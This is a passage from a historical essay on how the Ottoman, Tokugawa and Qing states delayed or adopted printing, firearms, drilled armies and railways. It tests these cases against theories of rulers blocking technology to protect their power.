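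None of this explains why Turkish printing began so late. European visitors often blamed the copyists, who stood to lose their living. Luigi Marsigli, who spent eleven months in Istanbul in 1679 and 1680, denied that there was any ban. He thought the Turks were protecting their scribes, whose number he put at 80,000. Scribes in Paris were angry too, but they delayed the press there for only about 20 years.

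The revolt of 1730 also counts against the copyists' importance. Rebels in Istanbul obtained the grand vizier's execution, drove Ahmed III from the throne and ransacked his palaces, but they left the press alone. İstanbul Tarihi rejects later claims that six thousand copyists joined the revolt and that the rebels destroyed the press. If the copyists had badly wanted to get rid of the press, they would hardly have found a better time. The licence may already have satisfied them, because it left religious books to be copied by hand.

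The licence excluded the subjects on which the religious scholars' authority rested, which supports Coşgel and colleagues' legitimacy explanation. They argue that this authority had already declined by the 1720s. A few families had taken over the senior posts (11 families supplied half of the 58 grand muftis appointed between 1708 and 1839), and corruption had damaged the reputation of the rest. Their explanation also fits the government's decision to lift the ban on Islamic subjects in 1802.

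But religious scholars helped to run the press almost from the start. Başaran shows that two former chief judges took it over after Müteferrika's death, and that other scholars worked as editors and correctors. A defender of the theory could say that the scholars accepted printing because they controlled it, but then neither their opposition nor their support could count against the theory.

The most direct evidence is for weak demand. In the 1670s the French scholar Antoine Galland saw an Istanbul bookseller fail to sell a printed copy of Avicenna's medical handbook, although handwritten copies cost far more. Müteferrika's successors produced one reprint before they gave up. In 1807 the head of the state-backed press reported that it would take years to clear his stock, and Mahmud II later complained that the books would not sell in ten years. A manager who died in 1821 left debts of 99,106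 kuruş, which the government wrote off.

Ayalon points out that Europe was also poor and mostly illiterate when printing spread there, so poverty and illiteracy can't be the whole explanation. The licence may have depressed sales, because it barred the kind of religious book that kept the Jewish presses in business. Still, sales remained poor for years after 1802, when the government allowed such books.

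Most plausibly, sultans before 1727 mostly neglected printing, perhaps with an informal bar on Arabic type, and few Muslim readers pressed them to change this. If so, the 280-year delay is a poor measure of how long a ruler can resist a technology he fears, and the case for the legitimacy model is weaker, because the model is meant to explain a long and deliberate ban.

### Why drill threatened the Janissaries

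Ottoman rulers encountered firearms in the 1380s, and the Janissaries began using them within a few decades. By the mid-sixteenth century most Janissaries carried guns, according to research cited by Coşgel and colleagues, and the government hired foreign experts whenever it needed them. Two centuries later the corps accepted muskets but objected to the way European armies now trained and organized the men who fired them.

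Eighteenth-century European infantry lived in barracks and drilled until they could load, fire and move together in battle. Few Janissaries still lived this way. Many were craftsmen or shopkeepers who also drew military pay, and people bought and sold the certificates that entitled the holder to it. The corps had far more names on its rolls than soldiers it could field. Regular drill would have taken these men away from their shops, and musters would have exposed the names that belonged to nobody.

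A separate army would have been worse still for the Janissaries, because the sultan could then have done without them. They had acted on this fear in 1622, when they overthrew Osman II amid rumours that he meant to replace them, and the rebels killed him. Their power over the throne also made them useful allies for religious scholars, guildsmen and others who disliked a sultan's policies.

Aksan (2011) prefers to call Ottoman military reform a cultural conversation, and warns against describing it as a simple transfer of European technology. Aksan adds that historians still have few details about the reforms or the people responsible. That is a reason to be careful with the usual picture of enlightened reformers and backward soldiers. A Janissary with a shop and a pay certificate had good reasons to oppose drill, whatever he thought of Europe.

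### Selim III and the New Order

In the war of 1768–1774 Russian troops repeatedly beat larger Ottoman armies near the Danube, and a Russian fleet burned the Ottoman fleet at Çeşme. The peace treaty ended the sultan's overlordship of the Crimea, which had a largely Muslim population, and Russia annexed it in 1783. The Ottomans' first response was modest. Baron de Tott, a French-trained officer, organized a small corps of rapid-fire artillery, and the government opened a school of mathematics for the navy. The Ottomans then fared badly in a second war, against both Russia and Austria.

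Selim III came to the throne in 1789, during that second war. He asked senior officials for written proposals, and after the peace of 1792 he began to raise a new infantry called the New Order (*Nizam-ı Cedid*). It had European drill and uniforms, barracks outside the city and its own treasury. Selim made little attempt to modernize the Janissaries and built the new force beside them.

| Year | Approximate strength of the New Order infantry |
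|---|---|
| 1797 | 2,500 |
| 1801 | 9,000 |
| 1806 | 23,000 |

The new troops were reasonably good. A detachment helped hold Acre against Napoleon Bonaparte in 1799. But about half the men were in Anatolia, and when Selim tried to extend recruitment to the Balkans in 1806, Janissaries and local notables gathered near Edirne to stop him. He called his troops back, and his opponents learned that he would give way.

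In May 1807, while the main army was again facing Russia on the Danube, auxiliary soldiers guarding the Bosphorus forts mutinied over an order to wear New Order uniforms. Selim never sent the new regiments against them. He disbanded the New Order, hoping to keep his throne, but the grand mufti ruled that the rebels could lawfully depose him, and on 29 May his cousin became sultan as Mustafa IV.

The following summer Alemdar Mustafa Pasha, a powerful notable from the Danube, marched on Istanbul to restore Selim, but Mustafa IV had Selim killed first. Alemdar then put Mustafa's half-brother on the throne as Mahmud II, and the new government quickly raised another drilled corps under a different name. In November 1808 the Janissaries rose again. Alemdar died in the revolt, and the rebels burned the new corps's barracks at Selimiye. According to İstanbul Tarihi, they also plundered the nearby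 printing house. The rebels of 1730 had spared Müteferrika's press, but by 1808 printing was part of the military programme that the Janissaries wanted to destroy.

### How Mahmud II succeeded

Mahmud had no drilled army left, but he kept his throne. During the revolt he had ordered the death of Mustafa IV, leaving himself the only living male of the dynasty. His enemies therefore had no one to replace him with, unlike Selim's, who had two other princes to choose from. Mahmud waited almost 18 years before he tried again to build a drilled army.

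He spent much of that time weakening the people who had helped bring down Selim. He removed provincial notables one after another, by dismissal, confiscation or war, and in 1822 his troops killed Ali Pasha of Yanina, perhaps the strongest of them. He promoted religious scholars who favoured him, enlarged the artillery and put loyal men in charge of it. He also gained allies among the Janissary commanders through bribes and appointments.

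The Greek revolt that began in 1821 badly damaged the Janissaries' reputation. They failed to suppress it, and Mahmud had to ask for help from Mehmed Ali, his governor in Egypt, who had drilled an army of peasants on European lines. The Egyptians landed in 1825 and soon recovered most of southern Greece. Their success made it much harder to argue that European drill was unfit for Muslims.

In May 1826 Mahmud announced a new drilled force drawn from the Janissaries. Each of their 51 battalions in the capital was to supply 150 men, for a total of 7,650. He presented the plan as a return to the corps's old discipline and promised that the instructors would be Muslims. He also had senior Janissary officers sign a pledge of support, so anyone who resisted would be breaking an agreement made by his own commanders.

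Drill began on 12 June, and the Janissaries revolted within three days. Mahmud brought out the banner of the Prophet and called on the faithful to join him. The leading scholars declared the rebels outlaws, and theology students and townspeople took up arms for the sultan. On 15 June his artillery bombarded the Janissary barracks and set them on fire. Thousands of Janissaries died in the fighting and the executions that followed. Mahmud abolished the corps within days of the revolt, 52 years after the defeat of 1774.

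The artillery and the support of the scholars probably mattered most to the different outcomes. Trained infantry can't explain them, because Selim had about 23,000 drilled soldiers when he fell and Mahmud had almost none when he won. Selim built a new army while the people who could stop him were still strong, and he would not let it fight. Mahmud isolated the Janissaries before he began building his. He also had luckier timing, because he was at peace with the great powers, while Selim faced the mutiny during a war with Russia.

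Selim and Mahmud both wanted the new army, but the Janissaries, who were supposed to guard them, refused it. Mahmud does not fit easily with Fedyukin's expectation that secure rulers leave things as they are, because Mahmud acted only once he was more secure at home than Selim had ever been. Fedyukin could reply that Mahmud became secure by defeating a series of domestic rivals, the last of whom were the Janissaries.

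### Nezib and the edict of 1839

For several years the reform made the empire weaker. Mahmud had destroyed his old infantry and had to recruit a new one, starting with a planned 12,000 men in the capital. Russia attacked in 1828, and its troops reached Edirne the next year. Mehmed Ali then rebelled against Mahmud. His son Ibrahim conquered Syria and routed the sultan's army at Konya in December 1832, and Mahmud accepted Russian troops on the Bosphorus to protect him. Acemoglu and Robinson's model leaves out this dangerous delay between destroying the old infantry and building a new one.

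The new army got its manuals quickly. İstanbul Tarihi reports that in 1831 the war ministry gave a newly arrived lithographer a workshop, and that within a few years he had printed instructions for infantry, artillery and officers. Lithography, which reproduces handwriting, reached Istanbul only a few decades after its invention in Germany.

In 1839 Mahmud tried to take Syria back. On 24 June, at Nezib, Ibrahim's Egyptians beat the Ottoman army in a few hours. Both sides had European-style infantry by then, so a lack of drill was no longer the obvious explanation for the defeat. Helmuth von Moltke, then a Prussian captain advising the Ottomans, had urged the commander to fall back to a stronger position, but he refused. Mahmud died a week later, before the news reached him, and his admiral then took the fleet to Alexandria and handed it to Mehmed Ali.

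The new sultan, Abdülmecid, was sixteen. On 3 November his foreign minister, Mustafa Reşid Pasha, read out an edict in the palace garden of Gülhane. The sultan promised to protect the life, honour and property of his subjects, whatever their religion. He also promised to hold trials in public and to replace tax farming, under which private contractors collected the revenue, with fixed taxes. Conscripts, who had often served for life, would serve for four or five years.

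The edict came less than five months after Nezib, and the defeat almost certainly affected its timing. The government needed the European powers to force Mehmed Ali out of Syria, and an edict of this kind was likely to please Britain in particular. The powers intervened in 1840, and the Egyptians withdrew. Nezib seems to have hurried along a programme that already existed. Officials had been working on changes to taxation and the law before the battle, and the limit on military service addressed a problem that the new army had created.

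### The officers of 1908

Mahmud opened a military academy in 1834, and later sultans added more military schools. The graduates read foreign languages, studied European armies and compared their own state with others. Abdülhamid II, who ruled from 1876, needed these officers but distrusted them. In 1878, as a disastrous war with Russia was ending, he suspended the parliament that the constitution of 1876 had created.

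Abdülhamid practised coup-proofing, which means organising an army so that it can't overthrow the ruler, and which often makes it fight less well. He restricted manoeuvres and live firing, kept the fleet at anchor, paid informers and favoured loyal officers who had risen from the ranks. He still had to defend the empire, so he also expanded the military schools and brought in German instructors. The schools continued to produce officers who thought he was ruining the empire.

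Some of them joined the Committee of Union and Progress, a secret society, usually known as the Young Turks, that wanted to restore the constitution. It was strongest in the Third Army in Macedonia, where officers were fighting guerrilla bands and feared that the European powers would take the province. In June 1908 the British king met the Russian tsar at Reval, and rumours spread that the two governments had agreed on Macedonia's future.

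On 3 July Major Ahmed Niyazi took to the hills with about 200 men, and other officers followed. Sultan Abdülhamid sent a trusted general, Şemsi Pasha, to crush them, but a young officer shot the general dead in Monastir on 7 July. Battalions that arrived from Anatolia refused to fight the rebels. On the night of 23 July the sultan gave in and restored the constitution.

He kept his throne for another nine months. In April 1909 soldiers in Istanbul mutinied, with support from dismissed officers who had come up through the ranks, and demanded that the academy-trained officers go. Troops from Macedonia marched on the capital and retook it, and on 27 April parliament deposed the sultan.

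## Japan: firearms under the Tokugawa and reform after 1853

Villagers and warriors in Japan kept guns throughout the rule of the Tokugawa shoguns, from 1603 until the winter of 1867–68, so the story that Japan gave up guns is about as unreliable as the story of the Ottoman ban on printing. The shoguns did restrict gun-making, shipbuilding and foreign trade. When American warships arrived in 1853, Japan had guns but lacked modern ones. The shogunate began making and buying modern guns within a few years, but it still fell to domains that had bought them too.

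### Perrin's claim and the guns in the villages

Portuguese traders brought matchlock muskets to Japan in 1543, and about fifty years later gunners made up some 30 per cent of Japanese armies. Noel Perrin, an American professor of English, argued in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) that the Japanese stopped using firearms after 1637 and stayed almost free of them for more than 200 years. The peasant uprising that began at Shimabara that year was the last serious fighting in Japan until the nineteenth century. Kirkus Reviews called Perrin's subject "history's one instance of successfully turning back the clock". The idea appealed to people who hoped governments could give up nuclear weapons in the same way.

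Historians of Japan mostly reject the claim that the country gave up guns under the Tokugawa. Enomoto (2018), in *Giving Up the Gun?*, collects the evidence that Japanese scholars have found against it since the 1980s, much of it from domain records. Villagers in some major parts of the Kumamoto domain owned 1,630 firearms in 1634, before the Shimabara uprising, and 2,173 in 1641, after it. Kumamoto lies across a bay from Shimabara, so if the uprising had led to general disarmament, the number of guns there should have fallen. In Matsumoto, in central Japan, villagers had over 1,000 guns in 1687, while the domain's warriors had 200. In the mountain villages of Shiiba, 955 households had 436 guns in 1745, and the number of guns had risen to 586 by 1836.

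The fate of the rebels' own weapons is even harder to reconcile with Perrin's account. After the uprising, the lord of Karatsu, one of the two domains involved, confiscated 324 firearms from the few surviving rebels in his territory. The shogunate then dismissed him for letting the revolt happen and chose a successor, who returned the guns to the villagers as soon as he took office in 1639.

These figures cover particular places, and nobody has a reliable national total. One estimate is that 150,000 to 200,000 guns were in circulation. It is based on the number of samurai, so it could be much too low if villagers elsewhere also owned more guns than warriors did.

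### How people used them

Villagers used guns mainly against the boar, deer and other animals that ate their crops. Officials sorted village guns by purpose. Farmers were supposed to frighten animals with blank shots, while licensed hunters could use live ammunition. A few people were allowed to keep a gun for self-defence. A hunter carried a wooden tag as his licence. A farmer's gun nominally belonged to his lord, who lent it to him for a season or a year.

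Villages did most of the day-to-day supervision. They kept track of the licences, paid for repairs and reported when a gun needed replacing. Enomoto describes a man who asked to keep his gun for another year, but his village judged him selfish and gave it to someone more trustworthy. The system missed many weapons. Before a planned official inspection in 1839, the leaders of Sanbagawa, a village north-west of Edo (now Tokyo), counted 94 guns and then found six more.

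The shogunate was much stricter about shooting people. In a 1610 order, it threatened to kill everyone in any village that used guns, bows or spears in a dispute over land or water. Villagers protesting against their lords' taxes sometimes fired guns as signals but rarely at anyone, and lords rarely fired on them. This restraint weakened in the 1840s, as gangs of landless men and masterless samurai began to trouble villages around Edo. Some villages later asked the authorities for military training.

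Warriors also kept using guns rather than returning to the sword. Lauro (2012), in *Displaying Authority*, finds that they carried guns in weddings, funerals and the processions of lords to Edo, and that marksmanship joined the traditional martial arts. Gunsmiths made fewer weapons but kept supplying the shogun's arsenals. Galindo García (2026), in *Tools and regalia*, similarly argues that a gun's meaning depended on its owner, so that a farmer's matchlock was a tool while much the same weapon in a lord's procession was a sign of rank.

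### What the shogunate restricted

The shogunate feared the domain lords more than it feared farmers. Several of the largest domains, including Satsuma and Chōshū in the south-west, had fought against the Tokugawa in 1600. From 1607 the shogunate required gunsmiths at Nagahama, one of the main centres of production, to clear their orders with its officials. It paid them a stipend even when they made nothing, so that they had less reason to sell guns without approval. The lords also had to spend alternate years in Edo and leave their wives and heirs there, which gave the shogun hostages and used up money the lords might have spent on soldiers.

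Controls on foreign trade closed off the other source of weapons, imports. The shogunate limited the building of ocean-going ships from 1605, and in the 1630s it made leaving or returning to Japan punishable by death. It expelled the Portuguese in 1639 and soon afterwards confined the Dutch to an artificial islet at Nagasaki. Trade continued with the Dutch, Chinese, Koreans and a few others, but under conditions that made it hard for a lord to import weapons in large numbers.

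At least one lord got around the rules. MLIT's *Gun Manufacturing Around Japan*, a text from the Japanese ministry responsible for tourism, describes how the lord of Sendai secretly sent craftsmen to learn the trade from the gunsmiths of Kunitomo, then set up a gun works in his own territory.

Historians disagree about whether these rules or the long peace held Japanese firearms back. *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)*, an essay on Perrin's book, quotes both sides. The historian Peter Lorge says that peace made the gunpowder revolution irrelevant, and Conrad Totman says that guns went out of style because war ended. Alexander Astroth replies that the shogunate deliberately ended manufacturing and innovation. *Japan and the wars of unification* (Lorge 2012) describes Japan's reaction to firearms as similar in most respects to that of other Asian states, which would leave little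 need for an explanation specific to Japan.

Production figures suggest that Astroth is right about quantity. Gunsmiths in Sakai, the other main centre, made 3,883 guns in 1653, when the country had been at peace for 15 years, and about 2,500 a year in the 1660s. Output dropped sharply in the early 1670s, after the shogunate tightened licensing around Edo, and again around 1700, after it extended the controls to the whole country. By then Sakai was making at most about 500 guns a year, and perhaps fewer than 50. Demand had not disappeared, since villagers still bought guns illegally.

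Peace better explains why the guns didn't improve. The Japanese knew by 1643 about flintlocks, which fire without a burning cord, and a Dutch captain gave one to the shogun in 1721, but flintlocks remained gifts and curiosities. Old matchlocks were good enough for farmers to scare off boars, and a lord was in no danger from having matchlocks when all his neighbours had them too.

Japan is a rather unusual case of blocking. The shogunate kept guns for itself and made it difficult for potential rivals to get more or better ones. This carried little risk while no foreign power threatened to invade. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, a threat affects a ruler's choice only if an invasion has some chance of succeeding, and for about two centuries the shoguns could reasonably think that it had none.

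### The shogunate rearms

News of China's defeat by Britain in 1842 led some Japanese gunners to reconsider their methods. Hoya, a historian at the University of Tokyo, explains that Japanese gunnery had emphasized the skill of the individual marksman, while European infantry fired together in ranks. A new school of gunnery, named after its founder Takashima Shūhan, introduced the European method. Also in 1842, the scholar Sakuma Shōzan judged Edo's coastal defences poor. But the shogunate was short of money, and Tokugawa Nariaki, the lord of Mito, tried and failed to raise funds for rearmament.

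Commodore Perry's visit in 1853 had a quicker effect. Within months the shogunate lifted its ban on building large ships. In 1855 it planned to make 10,000 muskets at a new armoury in Edo, and by Hoya's figures contracted gunnery teachers produced 8,000 in 1861. They copied a Dutch smoothbore musket of 1845.

By then, Western armies were changing from smoothbore muskets to rifles, whose grooved barrels make the bullet spin and fly straighter. Hoya cites a test in which twenty men fired ten shots each at a target six feet high and twenty feet wide. At 100 yards they hit it 149 times with smoothbore muskets and 189 times with Minié rifles. At 400 yards the muskets hit nine times and the rifles 105 times. Rifles began to arrive in Japan from the United States in 1860. In 1861 the shogunate, after several years of catching up on smoothbore muskets, made a new plan to produce 2,000 rifles and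 25 field guns.

In 1862 the shogunate began reforming its army. It set up Western-trained infantry, cavalry and artillery units, manned at first mostly by men from samurai families. It also conscripted men from the lands it ruled directly, and by 1867 conscripts made up about half the force. French instructors arrived in 1866, but according to Haym and Motin they trained only about 250 men, too few and too briefly to make much difference before the regime fell.

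A samurai traditionally went to war with his own attendants, who might include a groom, a spear-carrier and a man to carry his armour. The new rifle units needed large numbers of men with the same weapon, under a single command and on a common payroll, and the men's birth mattered little. The shogun was the head of the warrior class, yet Hoya concludes that the reform of military service he began threatened the existence of that class.

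The shogunate also had to let the domains rearm because it couldn't defend the whole coast by itself, though it had tried for more than two centuries to keep the lords from building modern armies. Acemoglu and Robinson's political replacement effect describes its position well. The shogunate risked defeat by foreigners if the country stayed weak, but lords strong enough to help defend it could also overthrow it.

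### What Satsuma and Chōshū learned

The two domains learned what Western guns could do from the fighting at Kagoshima and Shimonoseki in 1863 and 1864. In February 1865, Satsuma held a shooting contest in front of its lord. Experts with Japanese matchlocks fired from 200 yards at a metal target about three feet across. They mostly missed, and the bullets that hit left only faint white marks. Then an 11-year-old boy fired an American rifle that loaded at the back of the barrel instead of the muzzle. Three of his shots missed the bullseye, but all of them went halfway through the metal.

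The account comes from a draft history of the domain's weapons, and someone may have embellished it. The organizers were presumably trying to persuade their lord, and they chose a boy to make a point. Still, Satsuma's purchases fit the story. The deals Hoya lists at Nagasaki in 1867 and 1868 total 6,598 guns, most of which the domain bought from Western merchants. They included 680 short Enfield rifles at 12½ ryō (gold coins) each and 100 Snider rifles, which loaded at the back, at 26½ ryō each. Japanese workshops couldn't make the newer type, and buyers relied on imported ammunition for it.

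Chōshū moved at least as fast. When the shogunate sent an army against it in 1866, a samurai from the Kaga domain who watched the fighting near Kokura wrote that Chōshū's soldiers ran forward together, then scattered and hid, showing their faces only when they fired or crawled ahead. He noted that they had new breech-loading guns and no spears. The campaign failed, which showed the other domains that the shogunate's army was no longer strong enough to discipline them.

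In early January 1868, leaders from Satsuma and Chōshū, with allies at court, announced that the emperor was taking back the power the shoguns had exercised in his name, an event known as the Meiji Restoration. Their troops beat the Tokugawa army later that month, but the civil war continued into 1869. The new government told the domains joining its campaign to send riflemen and artillery and leave most other troops at home.

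Within five years or so, new weapons had changed how the riflemen fought, but the men kept older ideas of what a warrior did after winning. One soldier recorded in his diary that he had shot an enemy scout at close range and then taken the man's rifle, swords and head. Other soldiers pickled a defeated commander's head in salt and sent it back to their castle under guard.

### A government of former samurai

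The victors had gathered support with the slogan "Revere the Emperor, drive out the barbarians". Once in power, they kept their commitment to the emperor but gave up on expelling foreigners. In April 1868 the young emperor promised in the Charter Oath to seek knowledge throughout the world, and from 1870 the government sent selected students to universities abroad.

The new government then took control of the domains from their lords. In 1869 the lords handed their land and population registers to the emperor and became government officials. This broke the formal tie between a lord and his samurai, but the domains still existed. In 1871 the government abolished them and began replacing them with prefectures, a process that Haym and Motin say was complete in 1878. Abolishing the domains allowed the government to collect taxes across the whole country and disband the domains' separate armies.

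The Meiji government needed money to modernize. In 1872 it opened Japan's first railway, between Tokyo and Yokohama, with British engineers and a loan raised in London. It was also paying for a navy on the British model and an army on the French one. A new land tax provided steady revenue. Haym and Motin note that most landholders benefited from this tax, at the expense of small owners. The old tax had fallen on the village as a unit, but the new one fell on individuals, so villagers lost one of their usual ways of resisting the state together.

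Conscription followed in 1873. Ōmura Masujirō, a military reformer from Chōshū who had studied Western methods through Dutch books, had prepared the way for a national army before his death in 1869, and his successors finished the work. Farmers' sons could now become soldiers of the state with the same claim as the sons of samurai.

The samurai had a near-monopoly on fighting for the state and alone had the general right to wear two swords, though they had never been the only people to own weapons, as the village guns show. They lost both privileges within a few years. Rules of 1872 required civilians to get a licence for military firearms but did not restrict hunting guns. In 1876 an edict restricted the open wearing of swords to authorized people such as soldiers and police on duty. Former samurai could no longer use swords to show their status, but as Enomoto points out, they could still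 keep them at home, because the edict was meant to mark out the state's own servants. The government had also cut samurai stipends heavily in the early 1870s.

Some samurai rebelled. The largest revolt was in Satsuma in 1877, under Saigō Takamori, a leader of the Restoration. He had left the government after losing an argument over whether to invade Korea. Ōkubo Toshimichi, also from Satsuma, thought an invasion too risky because the Western powers might intervene. The conscript army defeated the rebels, and Saigō died. The rebels objected to a government that no longer gave their class a special place. They had not rejected guns, since Satsuma had been buying rifles by the thousand ten years earlier.

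The losses from reform fell largely on the people who had run the old system. The Tokugawa lost the shogunate, the lords lost their domains, and the samurai lost their incomes and their military role. A small group of former samurai, mostly from Satsuma and Chōshū, took over the government and kept much of the power for the next two decades.

### A change of mind or a change of rulers?

Japanese rulers changed their minds about weapons without first being overthrown. The Tokugawa shogunate made muskets and built an army of riflemen, and the leaders of Satsuma and Chōshū adopted foreign guns within two or three years of their own defeats.

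No shogun abolished the domains, a reform that took power from the lords who ruled them. The men who did so had just seized power and had the support of the armies of the two strongest domains, Satsuma and Chōshū. Acemoglu and Robinson observe that Meiji reform strengthened the central government by removing the lords, who were its main rivals. Modernizing the state therefore made the new rulers safer, whereas a shogun who tried to abolish the domains would have had to fight Satsuma and Chōshū.

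The Tokugawa might have made similar reforms had they won the civil war. Curtin thinks the two sides were so alike that either would probably have followed similar policies. The shogunate's use of conscripts partly supports this. But it conscripted men only from its own lands, and its difficulty in defeating even one domain in 1866 makes it hard to believe that it could have dissolved all of them by 1871. A victorious Tokugawa government would probably have adopted modern weapons about as quickly but centralized the state some years later.

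Fedyukin's theory that challengers use Westernization to defeat their rivals at home fits Japan only partly. Satsuma and Chōshū used Western rifles to bring down the shogunate, but they attracted supporters by promising to expel foreigners, and they adopted Westernization for the whole country after they had won. Foreign pressure also directly affected the shogunate, which began its musket and large-ship programmes years before either domain went to war with it.

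Refusing rifles would hardly have saved the shogunate, even though its fall seems to confirm the assumption in Acemoglu and Robinson's model that adopting a technology makes a ruler easier to remove. Under the old trade controls, a shogun who blocked a weapon could usually keep it from the lords as well. The treaties that followed Perry's visit opened ports to Western merchants, who would sell rifles to any domain that could pay. After that, the shogunate had little power to stop its rivals from modernizing their armies, whether or not it chose to modernize its own.

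## Qing China: arsenals, railways and the defeat of 1895

Within six years of losing its second war with Western powers, the Qing government had founded an arsenal and a naval shipyard that used foreign machinery. It did not endorse railways until 29 years after that defeat, and it laid little track until Japan had defeated it too. The length of China's delay therefore depends on the technology. Some of the officials keenest on guns and steamships opposed railways, and their reasons were better than foreigners in China usually acknowledged.

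### Guns and ships first

Britain went to war with China after Chinese officials destroyed British merchants' opium at Canton. It won this First Opium War in 1842, and the peace treaty gave it Hong Kong and opened five Chinese ports to its trade. A few officials bought foreign guns, and the scholar Wei Yuan urged the government to master foreign weapons so that it could resist the foreigners. But the court did very little for almost two decades, because it could still treat the war as trouble on a distant coast. That became much harder in 1860, when British and French troops drove the emperor from Beijing and burned his Summer Palace.

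By then the dynasty was also fighting the Taiping, rebels who held Nanjing from 1853 to 1864. While fighting them near Shanghai, Li Hongzhang, a provincial commander who became the best-known reformer of the next thirty years, saw what Western rifles could do. The rebellion was as urgent a reason to want better weapons as the Opium Wars were, so both help explain the arsenals.

Historians call the programme that followed "self-strengthening". The table shows the time from the end of each Opium War to the first lasting step with each technology.

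| Technology | First lasting step | Years after 1842 | Years after 1860 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large modern arsenal (Jiangnan, in Shanghai) | 1865 | 23 | 5 |
| Naval shipyard (Fuzhou) | 1866 | 24 | 6 |
| Chinese steamship company | 1872 | 30 | 12 |
| Long-distance telegraph under Chinese control | 1881 | 39 | 21 |
| Railways as court policy | 1889 | 47 | 29 |

Provincial officials ran most of these projects. Lee (2004), in *Railways, space and imperialism*, describes a court that tolerated and even supported modernization in the provinces but disliked Western innovations that came too close to it. Railways were harder to keep at a distance than an arsenal in Shanghai, because a railway network would eventually reach the capital.

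*A Proto-Developmental State?* describes how historians have revised the long-held scholarly view that self-strengthening was a folly. The movement's record in battle was nonetheless poor. In August 1884 a French squadron destroyed most of the Fuzhou fleet in less than an hour, beside the yard that had built many of the ships.

### The Wusong railway

Foreign merchants in Shanghai wanted a railway to Wusong, about nine miles away, where large ships anchored. They expected officials to refuse permission, so they didn't ask for it. O. B. Bradford, the American vice-consul, helped to start a company that bought a strip of land, supposedly for a road, at far more than the market price. Jardine, Matheson and Co., a British trading firm, then took over the scheme and built a narrow-gauge railway on the land.

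In *Confucian Patriotism and the Destruction of the Woosung Railway, 1877*, Pong (1973) follows the dispute through British and Chinese official papers. Trial runs began on 14 February 1876. Feng Junguang, the senior Qing official in Shanghai, protested in writing six days later and in person three days after that. He complained that the company had not applied for permission. Pong notes that this complaint was partly a bargaining move. When the British diplomat William Mayers asked an official in Beijing how an application would have been answered, the official replied at once that it would have been refused.

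The line opened around the beginning of July. Trains covered the distance in under half an hour, and riding them became a fad. In August a train killed a man on the track, and the company suspended service while the two governments negotiated. Mayers went to Nanjing in October for the final talks. He had little sympathy for the company and admitted privately that the local authorities had protested at the right time.

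The Qing government agreed to buy the railway for 285,000 taels, a tael being a little over an ounce of silver. It paid in instalments while the company ran the trains, and the company handed over the line on 20 October 1877. Officials closed it, took up the rails and shipped the equipment to Taiwan, where the reforming official Ding Richang hoped to rebuild it. He couldn't find the money, and most of the rails rusted. Taiwan eventually got a railway, built largely by soldiers. Stringer (1922), in *The Chinese railway system*, reports that it was 11 miles long by 1889 and that about 30 miles were running when Japan took the island in 1895.

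The men who closed the Wusong line did not oppose Western technology. Feng had managed the Jiangnan Arsenal. His superior Shen Baozhen, the governor-general at Nanjing, had directed the Fuzhou shipyard, and the coal mines he opened in Taiwan in 1875 had a mechanized tramway. Sheng Xuanhuai, who helped negotiate the purchase, later managed steamships, telegraphs and railways, and in 1911 he drafted the railway policy that helped set off the revolution. Li Hongzhang, who was planning a railway for his own coal mines, had told Feng in May 1876 that Shen's policy was unrealistic.

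### Why officials removed it

When Qing officials debated railways in 1866–67, their main objections were that railways would help foreign armies advance, disturb *feng shui* (the spiritual forces in the landscape), offend officials and peasants, and ruin people's livelihoods. Lee writes that the court was also hostile to railways because they would bring in many foreigners and Westernized Chinese to work along the track and would need large foreign loans.

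Fears about *feng shui* were probably not decisive at Wusong. Bodies and Structures 2.0's *China's First Railroads* finds little sign of them in two illustrated Chinese accounts of the first railways, from about 1884. One of the writers regretted the loss of the Wusong line, and the main concern seems to have been who built and owned a railway. The evidence is thin, because illustrated papers in Shanghai reflected the views of readers who were used to foreign novelties, and northern villagers may have felt differently. But passengers crowded onto the Wusong trains, and by the company's account half its shareholders were Chinese.

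Job losses can't have mattered much on a nine-mile line that carried mostly day trippers. They were a more serious worry in the north, where thousands of carters and boatmen moved goods between the coast and Beijing. The government had recently put down several large rebellions and had reason to fear crowds of unemployed men.

Fear of foreign control fits the Wusong case best. Foreigners had built the railway on Chinese soil by calling it a road, and the British consul reported that the company certainly contemplated extending it. Shen had no basic objection to railways in Chinese hands, which explains how he could run a tramway in Taiwan but close the Wusong line. The military worry was also sound. In June 1900 Admiral Edward Seymour set out for Beijing by train with about 2,000 foreign troops, but he had to turn back after the Chinese cut the line. *Directory and Chronicle 1915* (1915),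 a handbook for foreigners in the region, concedes that the imperial troops were wise, from their point of view, to destroy track.

*Merchants, Mandarins, and the Railway*, an article about the Wusong line, argues instead that the government could not raise the capital for railways. Ding's failure in Taiwan and the northern line's years of money shortages support this. According to Wang's review (2022) of *The Dragon and the Iron Horse*, Ralph William Huenemann found that private investors and officials in China had little interest in putting money into railways because the returns were too low.

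A shortage of capital helps explain why the Qing built so few railways, but it explains less well why they removed one. They had already paid 285,000 taels for the finished line, which was earning an income and would have cost little to run. The shortage also came partly from fear of foreign control. Foreign banks would have lent the money, but the government avoided large foreign loans until 1895 because it feared what lenders would ask for in return.

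In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, adopting a technology always improves a ruler's chance of surviving an invasion, so the model doesn't allow for Shen's fear that a foreign-run railway would help an invader. If he was right, a greater external threat was a reason to block the railway.

### From a coal tramway to the war with Japan

China's first lasting railway was built in 1881, when Li's mining company at Kaiping, north-east of Tianjin, laid six or seven miles of track from Tangshan to get its coal to a canal. The company had told the court that mules would pull the wagons, but Claude Kinder, its British engineer, then built a small locomotive from spare parts. After the war with France, Li presented railways as a way to move troops along the coast, and by 1888 he had extended the line to Tianjin.

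He next proposed extending the line to Tongzhou, just outside Beijing. Opponents objected that it would carry an enemy to the capital and put carters and boatmen out of work. As a compromise, Zhang Zhidong, another governor-general, suggested a trunk line running inland from the outskirts of Beijing to Hankou on the Yangzi. An enemy landing on the coast could not easily seize it. In 1889 the court approved Zhang's plan and accepted that China needed railways.

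The route answered the old military objection, but the project still lacked money. The court soon moved the funds to a line towards Manchuria because it was worried about Russia. Rosenbaum (1976), in *Railway Enterprise and Economic Development*, finds that political opposition and lack of capital held up significant progress for almost 15 years after 1881. By 1895 the government had finished only the track from Tianjin to Shanhaiguan, where the Great Wall meets the sea, and could not extend it into Manchuria.

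In 1894 China and Japan went to war over Korea. The Chinese northern fleet had two German-built battleships larger than anything in the Japanese navy, but it lost the main battle in September and surrendered the following February. On land the Japanese drove the Chinese out of Korea and into Manchuria, well beyond the end of the railway. The peace treaty of April 1895 gave Taiwan to Japan and required China to pay 200 million taels, more than twice the government's yearly revenue.

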